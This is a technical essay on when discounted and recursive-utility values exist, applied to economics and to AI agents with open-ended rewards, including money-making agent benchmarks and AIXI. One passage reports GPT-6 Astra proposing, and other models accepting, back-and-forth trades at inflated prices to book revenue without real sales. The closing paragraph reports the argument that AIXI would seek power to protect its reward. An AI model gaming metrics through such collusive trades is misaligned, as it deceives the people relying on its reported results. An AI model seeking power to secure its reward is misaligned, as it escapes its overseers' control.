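Choosing how much to consume can have the same effect. In a model based on Weil (1993), Bloise and colleagues let an agent save at a constant safe return R. For ψ = 2 and β = 0.95, a value exists if R is below about 1.108 but not if R is above it. Suppose R is 1.12 and the agent has no other income. Its value is finite if it consumes 2 percent of its wealth each period, but infinite if it consumes a constant share below about 1.07 percent, because the wealth it leaves invested then grows fast enough to outweigh discounting.

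Even when the best value is finite, no policy may attain it. Bloise and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions. If v is the value from tomorrow on, action A gives √v today when v is positive and −√(−v) when it is negative, action B gives √(1+v) − 1, and action C gives −0.2 + v/3. Values must lie between −1 and 1. Suppose we give each plan the least value it can have. Repeating A or B forever is then worth −1, and repeating C forever is worth −0.3. Using B once before switching to C forever is worth −0.16, using it twice −0.09, and three times −0.04. Delaying the switch further raises the value towards zero, but an agent that never switches gets −1. If we instead give each plan the greatest value it can have, repeating A forever attains the best value, because it is worth 1, the highest value allowed.

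### When dynamic programming works

Ren and Stachurski (2018), in *Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences*, give conditions under which the answer to all three questions is yes. They start from two functions of the state that serve as lower and upper bounds on value whatever action the agent takes. If the equation's right-hand side is also convex in tomorrow's value, and the upper bound holds with some room to spare, they prove that:

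- Each stationary policy has exactly one value between the bounds.
- The Bellman equation has exactly one continuous solution between them, and this solution is the best value.
- Iteration from any continuous starting guess between the bounds converges to it at a geometric rate.
- A policy is optimal if and only if it chooses a maximising action in every state, and at least one such policy exists.

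The argument uses convexity because maximisation preserves it. The pointwise maximum of several convex functions is convex, which need not hold for concave functions. For γ above 1, the argument uses v^(1−γ), which falls as value rises, so the agent minimises it instead. Concavity then replaces convexity, because the pointwise minimum of several concave functions is concave.

Ren and Stachurski's main results for Epstein–Zin preferences cover γ above 1/ψ, with positive, continuous payoffs and a compact set of states, so payoffs lie between two positive constants. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak also assume such constants, but they allow any γ and ψ other than 1. They point out that Ren and Stachurski compare a policy only with other stationary policies, and they prove that their own optimal stationary policy is at least as good as any policy, including those that depend on the whole history.

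Ren and Stachurski extend their results to unbounded rewards for ψ below 1 and γ above 1/ψ. The reward here is C^(1−1/ψ), which grows without bound as the payoff C approaches zero. Their assumptions still keep the payoff below a fixed ceiling, so the extension doesn't cover payoffs that grow without limit. It also requires, in effect, that every action pass the growth-rate test by a common margin.

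### Admitting only plans that can be evaluated

When some plans have no defined value, the usual remedy is to exclude them. In continuous time, Tai calls an investor's strategy "Epstein–Zin evaluable" if the utility equation has a unique solution for it with a finite integral. A theorem about the best evaluable strategy doesn't cover strategies outside that class. Tai remarks that a strategy may be excluded only because the equation can't evaluate it, not because it is worse.

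In Tai's example, an investor never consumes anything. The budget allows this plan, but if ψ is below 1 the equation has no finite value for it, because C^(1−1/ψ) is infinite at C = 0. Excluding the plan treats the worst possible choice as unavailable.

In that case the exclusion does little harm, since the investor would never choose the plan. Similarly, in the exposure example with γ = 2 and ψ = 0.5, exposures above about 2.94 have no positive value, and a maximising agent loses nothing by ignoring them.

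At γ = 0.5 and ψ = 2, however, the same rule, which excludes plans of infinite value, rules out the exposures with the highest risk-adjusted growth. The agent may choose an exposure of 1.15, which gives a value of about 15,000 times its payoff, but not 1.2, where risk-adjusted growth is faster. Every exposure that remains has a finite value, but none is best, because the agent can always gain by moving a little closer to the threshold.

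For θ between 0 and 1, the generalised utility of Herdegen and colleagues covers every plan, so none is excluded. They approximate a plan by a sequence of plans that the equation can evaluate, from below if γ is less than 1 and from above if γ is greater than 1. The utilities move in one direction along the sequence, so they have a limit, which is the same for every such sequence and defines the plan's utility. The investor can then compare all the plans that the budget allows. Using this definition, Tai proves that in a market with changing returns, the best value over all plans equals the best value over those the equation can evaluate. Excluding the other plans therefore doesn't lower the best value in that market, though showing this required a theorem that covers them.

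When θ is above 1, Tai admits only plans with a unique proper utility. If γ is also above 1, the optimality proof requires an even smaller class of plans.

Extended utilities keep plans of infinite value in the comparison, but they can't rank them, so one also has to restrict the market. Bayraktar and Lawless consider the share of wealth that an investor would consume if current investment opportunities lasted forever, and assume that it never falls below some positive constant. With the venture above, ψ = 2, a safe return of zero and a discount rate of 5.13 percent a year, which corresponds to β = 0.95, the share is

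0.1026 − 0.125/γ.

The second term is the highest risk-adjusted growth any exposure can provide, so the assumption requires the best exposure to pass the growth-rate test. The assumption fails at γ = 0.8, which is within the theorem's range, because the share would be −5.4 percent.

### Bounds that hold for every policy

To guarantee a finite best value, one has to bound growth over all actions and states at once. For ψ above 1, Bloise and colleagues give a way to do this. One looks for a positive function f of the state and a growth factor ρ such that, for every state x and action a,

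C(x,a) ≤ f(x) and (E[f(x′)^(1−γ) | x, a])^(1/(1−γ)) ≤ ρf(x).

If βρ^(1−1/ψ) is below 1, some multiple of f is an upper bound on the value of every policy. It isn't enough for each policy to have Λ below 1, because the values of Λ can get arbitrarily close to 1, as they do in the example with exposures below 1.16.

With γ = 2 and ψ = 2, we can take f to be the payoff itself and ρ to be exp(0.0625). The smallest multiple that works is 6.35, which equals the value of a constant exposure of 1.25. Because the inequality holds one period at a time, it also covers policies that change the exposure over time. The agent therefore can't gain by varying its exposure.

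One can also find a common bound without knowing γ precisely. For any γ of zero or more, the certainty equivalent of growth is at most expected growth, which is exp(0.1w). If the agent can't borrow, w is at most 1, so risk-adjusted log growth never exceeds 0.1. This is just below the limit of 0.1026, so every policy has a finite value. Bloise and colleagues also rule out borrowing, and use the same kind of bound for an investor whose expected return on a risky asset can take any value.

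At unit elasticity, discounting no longer limits how fast growth can be, but a finite best value still requires a common bound. For a risk-neutral agent (γ = 0), every exposure w gives thin-tailed growth and a finite value, with log(V/C) = 1.9w, so the agent always wants more exposure and the value has no upper limit. If the log of the one-period certainty equivalent of growth never exceeds a finite ḡ, in any state and for any action, then log(V/C) is at most 19ḡ for β = 0.95.

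Thin tails under each constant action don't imply thin tails under every policy either. Suppose the agent observes a normally distributed signal h each period, independent of everything else, and sets its exposure to exp(h). Growth is normal given the exposure, but its volatility is now log-normal, as in the model with no solution at unit elasticity. With γ = 2 and ψ = 1, this policy has a value of zero, although every constant exposure has a positive value. A maximising agent would avoid this policy. Capping exposure gives every policy thin tails, because growth can then differ from zero by at most a constant plus a fixed multiple of the size of a normal shock.

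Bloise and colleagues note that Christensen's uniqueness result can carry over to the Bellman equation if his discounting condition holds for every policy between common bounds. But his thin-tailed class depends on the long-run distribution of the state, which varies with the policy, so a candidate value can have thin tails under one policy and heavy tails under another.

For the thin-tail condition to apply uniformly, E[exp(k|g|)] must stay below a single numerical limit for each k under every policy, rather than merely be finite. The limit must also hold conditional on every current state and action, because the agent compares policies from its current state, and an unconditional limit controls only each policy's average value over its own long-run distribution. Elasticities above 1 also require the common margin in the growth-rate test, which a bound on tail thickness alone does not provide.

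## Long-horizon AI agents with open-ended rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward R_t in each period, and its objective is usually the expected discounted sum of these rewards. The reward corresponds to per-period utility in the additive recursion, except that it can be negative. Designers usually keep the sum finite by bounding the reward or ending the task after a fixed time. If the reward is an open-ended quantity, such as money, and the task has no end date, a value may not exist.

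### What keeps standard objectives finite

Suppose the size of the reward never exceeds R_max. Then

|V_t| ≤ R_max + βR_max + β²R_max + … = R_max/(1−β).

With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of β = 0.99, every value lies between −100 and 100. The same bound holds for every policy, so the best value is also finite. It also holds for the risk-sensitive recursion V_t = R_t − βτ log E_t exp(−V_{t+1}/τ), because a certainty equivalent always lies between the worst and best outcomes. In this case, there is no need to test growth rates or tails.

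A task that ends after n periods has a finite value if each period's reward has a finite expectation. With a risk-sensitive objective, finite expectations may not be enough, as the earlier example of compounding losses showed.

A third option is to maximise the average reward, the limit of E[R_1 + … + R_n]/n as n grows. This needs no discount factor, but rewards in any finite stretch of time don't affect the limit. An agent that earns nothing for a million periods and then 1 forever has the same average as one that earns 1 from the start. The limit is also infinite if the reward rises without bound. For example, if the reward rises by 0.1 each period, the average over n periods is about 0.05n.

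For payoffs that compound, one can average log growth instead. After an adjustment for risk, this average equals log M, where M is the quantity from the growth-rate test. So M can be used as an objective as well as a test of whether discounted values exist. It can rank policies even when their discounted values are all infinite, but a one-off gain, however large, does not change M.

Clipping replaces any reward outside a range with the nearest end of the range. Mnih and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 so that the same training settings would work for many Atari games. Clipping guarantees a finite value but can change which policy is best. For example, if one policy earns 1 every period and another earns 100 every tenth period, the second earns ten times as much on average before clipping but only a tenth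 as much after.

Rescaling unbounded rewards by a constant leaves them unbounded. It doesn't change the ranking of policies under the additive objective, but it can under the risk-sensitive one. There, multiplying every reward by k has the same effect on the ranking as dividing τ by k. An agent that records its profits in cents instead of dollars is therefore 100 times as sensitive to risk, unless its designer also adjusts τ. Epstein–Zin preferences avoid this problem because doubling every payoff doubles the value.

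### Agents that try to make money

Several recent benchmarks score AI agents on how much money they make. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes episodic tasks, which end when the agent reaches a goal, from continuing tasks, which have no natural end, and treats running a business as a continuing task. In its simulation, a language model runs up to four online stores and tries to finish the year with as much money as possible. *MerchantBench* (2026) also simulates a year of online selling. The agent runs a software company in *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) and a vending machine in *Vending-Bench 2* (Andon Labs). *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee supply chain in which six firms, each run by an AI agent, trade with one another.

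Agents have also been tested with real money. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude ran a small office shop for about a month, with instructions to generate profits. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models start businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 lost money.

| Benchmark | Starting money | Horizon | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
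| E-Commerce Bench | ¥100,000 | 365 simulated days | final assets | GPT-5.6 Sol averaged ¥1,431,425 |
| CEO-Bench | $1 million | 500 simulated days | final cash | Claude Fable 5 reached $47.1 million in its best run |
| Vending-Bench 2 | $500 | 1 simulated year | final bank balance | GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 |
| CoffeeBench | $7,000 | 90 simulated days | net income | Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged $15,925 |
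| Make Me a Million-Bench | $1,000 per business | 77 hours | profit | GPT-6.2 Astra lost $89 per business on average |

(The CEO-Bench figure comes from the Chinese news site 金融界, in *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026).)

The scores have no stated ceiling, but every task has an end date. In the simulations, bankruptcy rules also limit losses, and the market can absorb only a limited number of sales. The expected score is therefore finite for practical purposes, and the existence problem would arise only if the same task continued forever.

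How one averages the runs also implies an attitude to risk. Andon Labs' leaderboard offers both arithmetic and geometric means. The arithmetic mean of final balances is the certainty equivalent of a risk-neutral agent, and the geometric mean is that of an agent with γ = 1. A single run that ended with nothing would reduce the geometric mean to zero.

These objectives are a poor guide to how the models behave. The models receive the objective as an instruction and can act on it without calculating an expected value. Chen and colleagues gave every model the same goal, but Claude Fable 5 kept adjusting its strategy late into the run, while Claude Opus 4.8 became more passive once it had built up a cash reserve. Even if an idealised, endless version of the goal has no finite value, it doesn't follow that a trained model pursuing the goal would take extreme risks or be unable to choose.

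### Four kinds of reward

The theorems from the earlier sections give different tests for different kinds of reward. Economists proved these theorems with consumers and investors in mind, so applying them to an AI agent's reward is an inference. The tests in the table below take the agent's policy as given. The middle column is for the ordinary discounted sum.

| Reward | Additive value is finite if | Test for recursive utility |
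| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded | β < 1 | β < 1 |
| Stationary increments | the average size of a change is finite | thin-tailed changes guarantee a risk-sensitive value for every β < 1 |
| Compounding and positive | β times the long-run expected growth factor is below 1 | growth-rate test, Λ < 1, for Epstein–Zin preferences with ψ ≠ 1 |
| Log of a compounding quantity | the average size of log growth is finite | thin-tailed log growth guarantees a risk-sensitive value for every β < 1 |

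With stationary increments, the expected size of the reward grows at most linearly, and discounting outweighs linear growth. An ordinary reinforcement learning objective is therefore well defined here even without thin tails. For example, the increments can follow a Student-t distribution with more than one degree of freedom.

Tails matter once the agent is risk-sensitive. If changes in the reward, Δ, are independent across periods, substituting V_t = R_t/(1−β) + K into the risk-sensitive recursion gives

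K = −βτ/(1−β) · log E[exp(−Δ/(τ(1−β)))].

This is finite if losses have a finite exponential moment of order 1/(τ(1−β)), so here too only the lower tail matters. If the probability of a loss larger than x falls like exp(−rx), K is finite only if the agent's horizon, 1/(1−β), is below rτ. With r = 0.02 and τ = 10,000, the horizon must be shorter than 200 periods, so β must be below 0.995. An exponential tail therefore limits how patient the agent can be, but a thinner tail does not.

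Whether an endless task has a finite value can depend on whether its reward compounds, as a result from Vending-Bench 2 illustrates. GPT-6 Astra's balance rose on average from $500 to $15,515 in a year. Suppose the task never ended, each day's reward was the current balance, and β was 0.999 per day. If the balance kept rising by $41 a day, the additive value would be finite and equal to that of a constant balance of about $41,600. If the balance instead grew by 0.95 percent a day, which would also turn $500 into $15,515 in a year, the value would be infinite. It would be finite only for β below about 0.9906. If the reward were the log of this compounding balance, the value would be finite with β at 0.999, and equal to that of a constant balance of about $6.1 million.

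Steady gains are more plausible than compounding for one vending machine, because it has a limited number of customers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in a year. A company that can reinvest in new locations might compound for longer. The right assumption depends on what would happen after the simulation ends, which the score does not measure.

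A limit on real resources also doesn't necessarily limit the recorded reward. When Sugiura and colleagues gave two coffee roasters a revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that they sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could book revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted. Such trades can raise recorded revenue without any more coffee reaching a customer. The benchmark's main score is net income, and its rules remove most of the gain there by valuing leftover stock at no more than its cost or recent market price, with a fixed ceiling on that price. A designer who relies on R_max therefore has to bound the reward the agent receives, not just the activity the reward is supposed to measure.

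### Agents that consider every computable environment

AIXI is a theoretical agent, introduced by Marcus Hutter, that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. No computer can run it exactly, but researchers use it as a model of ideal general intelligence. The standard version is defined so that its value is finite. *Quantum AIXI* (2025), for example, states it with rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor and a finite lifetime. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists a specified horizon or discounting scheme among the core assumptions behind AIXI's optimality.

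De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, asked what happens if such an agent has an unbounded utility function instead. He makes three main assumptions:

- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a program can calculate a lower bound on that probability from the environment's description.
- Utility depends only on the infinite sequence of the agent's perceptions.
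- Utility is "computably unbounded" from above. This means that a program can recognise some finite sequences of perceptions that guarantee at least a certain utility, whatever comes next, and there is no limit to the guarantees it can find.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, expected utility is always undefined.

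Suppose each extra bit in an environment's description halves the environment's probability, and one environment gives the agent a utility of 2^k whatever it does. The description has to specify k, which takes about 2 log₂ k bits. The environment's probability is therefore at least some constant times 1/k², and it contributes at least the same constant times 2^k/k² to expected utility. This is about 10 times the constant for k = 10 and about 10^26 times the constant for k = 100. The sum of these contributions over all k is infinite.

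De Blanc's proof covers any prior that meets the first assumption, including priors that fall much faster. It uses B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs before halting. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program whose output sets a new maximum, de Blanc constructs an environment that runs the program and then provides perceptions with at least as much utility as the program's output. The inverse of the environment's probability is at most a computable function of n, so B(n) exceeds this inverse infinitely often. Infinitely many environments therefore contribute at least 1 each to expected utility, and the sum can't converge.

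More data doesn't solve the problem. An environment can reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and then provide the enormous utility. Such an environment predicts the past perfectly, so the evidence never lowers its probability. Changing the agent's policy doesn't help either, because these environments ignore the agent's actions.

This is worse than the problem with Student-t growth, where an agent with γ = 1 still had a finite value. Here the mean diverges, and taking the log of utility doesn't help because the log of a computably unbounded utility is also computably unbounded.

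But a discounted sum can be bounded even when the rewards are unbounded. If the reward starts at zero and can change by at most 1 each period, the sum can't exceed β/(1−β)², which is 9,900 for β = 0.99. De Blanc's theorem then doesn't apply, and the universal agent has a finite value. The limit on changes has to hold in every environment the agent considers. A designer could enforce it by clipping changes in the reward instead of the reward itself.

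De Blanc suggests four ways to avoid this problem. The first is to let utility depend on something other than perceptions, which he considers more natural because people care about their families, not only their perceptions of them. The second is to use an uncomputable utility function, such as the Kolmogorov complexity of the perceptions (the length of the shortest program that generates them). This function is unbounded, but an environment with a short description can't give the agent much utility. The third is to have the agent consider fewer environments. The fourth, which De Blanc thinks may be the simplest, is to bound utility. His earlier *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves, in a simpler setting, that expected utilities converge for a computable utility function if and only if the function is bounded.

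### Continuity and the timing of rewards

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to utility functions other than a sum of rewards. They prove that an optimal policy exists if utility is continuous, meaning that the future can change utility less and less as the history gets longer. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous because the rewards after the first n periods contribute at most β^n R_max/(1−β).

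Their paper avoids de Blanc's result, though it isn't a direct reply to him. Each period has only finitely many possible actions and perceptions, so the set of infinite histories is compact. A continuous function on a compact set is bounded, so their agents all have bounded utility.

Bounded utility alone would not guarantee an optimal policy. In one of their examples, an agent that does not discount the future can collect a single reward of 1 − 1/t at any time t, which is 0.9 at time 10 and 0.99 at time 100. Waiting one more period is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is optimal. Utility never exceeds 1, but it isn't continuous. A history in which the agent never collects the reward is worth 0, even though histories worth almost 1 can match it for arbitrarily many periods.

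Wyeth and Hutter also consider environments whose programs stop making predictions. One can interpret this as the agent's death or as ignorance about what happens next. For ignorance, they assume the worst case among all possible continuations, as some models of ambiguity aversion do. In their example, a safe action pays 1, and a risky one pays 2 but ends the predictions with probability one half. With a discount weight of 2^(−t), always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3 if the end of predictions means death. If it means ignorance, the worst case afterwards is a reward of 1 per period, and the risky policy is worth 4/3. Both interpretations give finite values, but they rank the two policies differently.

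### Recursive utility in learning algorithms

Most reinforcement learning methods assume an additive objective, but *Q-Learning for Risk-Sensitive Control* (Borkar, 2002) adapts Q-learning to a risk-sensitive average of the kind that defines log M. It assumes finitely many states, which keeps rewards bounded.

Economists use neural networks to solve models with recursive utility that have too many state variables for a grid. Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, describes the general approach of turning a model's equations into errors that training minimises. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility Using First-order Conditions*, apply it to Epstein–Zin and risk-sensitive preferences. They cite Christensen's theorem among the foundations for their equations, but their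 applications are economic models, not AI agents with open-ended rewards.

To estimate a certainty equivalent from simulated values, one has to transform the values, average them and transform the average back. The resulting estimate is biased in finite samples, and the error can be large when rare outcomes matter. Suppose tomorrow's value is 1 with probability 0.99 and 0.1 with probability 0.01. With γ = 10, the certainty equivalent is 0.17. But a sample of 50 draws has a 60 percent chance of containing no bad outcome, which would make the estimate 1. Peng and colleagues train a separate network to learn the certainty equivalent for each state and action, which avoids recalculating it at every step. The network still learns from simulated outcomes, so it can't learn about disasters that never appear in them.

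Peng and colleagues test their solutions by checking how closely the two sides of the Bellman equation agree in new simulated states. The errors are mostly between 0.0001 and 0.001, and the solutions closely match those from conventional methods where these are available. This is good evidence that the method works for models known to have a solution, but not that a solution exists, because the check covers only states the simulation visits. Christensen's model without a solution would also look well behaved over a limited range of states like this.

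A small Bellman error can be misleading even without rare states. Suppose a positive reward compounds so that β times its expected growth factor is 1.001, which makes the additive value infinite. If a solver proposes a value of 10,000 times the current reward, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is 10,011 times the reward, so the two sides differ by only 0.11 percent. A solver that treats the equation as ordinary algebra would return −1,000 times the reward, which satisfies the equation exactly even though a stream of positive rewards can't have a negative value. Averaging simulated returns doesn't reveal the problem either, because a finite sample of finite returns always has a finite average.

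### What the remedies cost

A finite horizon is the easiest remedy, but it makes the end date part of the objective. In Vending-Bench 2, unsold stock doesn't count towards the score, so an agent that maximises its score should run down its inventory before the year ends. CoffeeBench reduces this incentive by giving leftover stock some value, which acts as a terminal value that the designer has to choose.

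Moving the end date forward each day creates a different problem. In Wyeth and Hutter's waiting example, an agent with a fixed deadline of 365 days would act on the last day and receive a reward of 0.997. An agent that always plans for the next 365 days would put off acting every day and receive nothing.

Taking the log of payoffs turns compounding into addition, but it also changes the agent's goals. The agent values going from $1 million to $2 million only as much as going from $1 to $2, and it treats losing everything as infinitely bad. The log is also defined only for positive payoffs, while profits can be negative. Other concave functions don't remove the problem of extreme losses, because any nonconstant concave function defined for all real numbers is unbounded below. If losses can be arbitrarily large, the tail of their distribution still matters.

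Bounding utility works for any probability distribution, including a universal prior. The main objection concerns small probabilities. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2024) consider a chain of gambles in which each step slightly reduces the probability of winning but greatly increases the prize. If every step is an improvement and preferences are transitive, the agent should prefer the last gamble to the first. With a 1 percent relative reduction at each step, the chance of winning after 2,000 steps is about two in a billion. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies this preference. To avoid recklessness, one must either give up transitivity or accept that at some point no prize, however large, can compensate for a slightly lower chance of winning, a view they call timid. They argue that recklessness, timidity and giving up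 transitivity all have serious drawbacks.

Bounded utility makes an agent timid. Suppose an agent's utility from a payoff x is x/(1+x), which never reaches 1. A sure payoff of 199 has a utility of 0.995. A gamble with a 99 percent chance of a larger payoff and a 1 percent chance of nothing has an expected utility below 0.99, however large the payoff, so the agent must choose the sure 199. For an AI system, this may be more acceptable than staking everything on a minute chance, but that is a judgement about what the system should do, and it doesn't follow from the mathematics, which shows only that the value is finite.

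An agent with bounded utility can still have a strong incentive to protect its reward, even when it can no longer increase it. Suppose the agent already receives the maximum reward of 1 each period and has a 99 percent chance of keeping it for another period. If β is 0.99 and losing the reward is permanent, the value of this position is about 50. Raising the chance to 99.9 percent raises the value to about 91. Wyeth and Hutter note the argument that AIXI would seek power for this kind of reason, whatever rewards its creators chose, even though its standard objective is finite.
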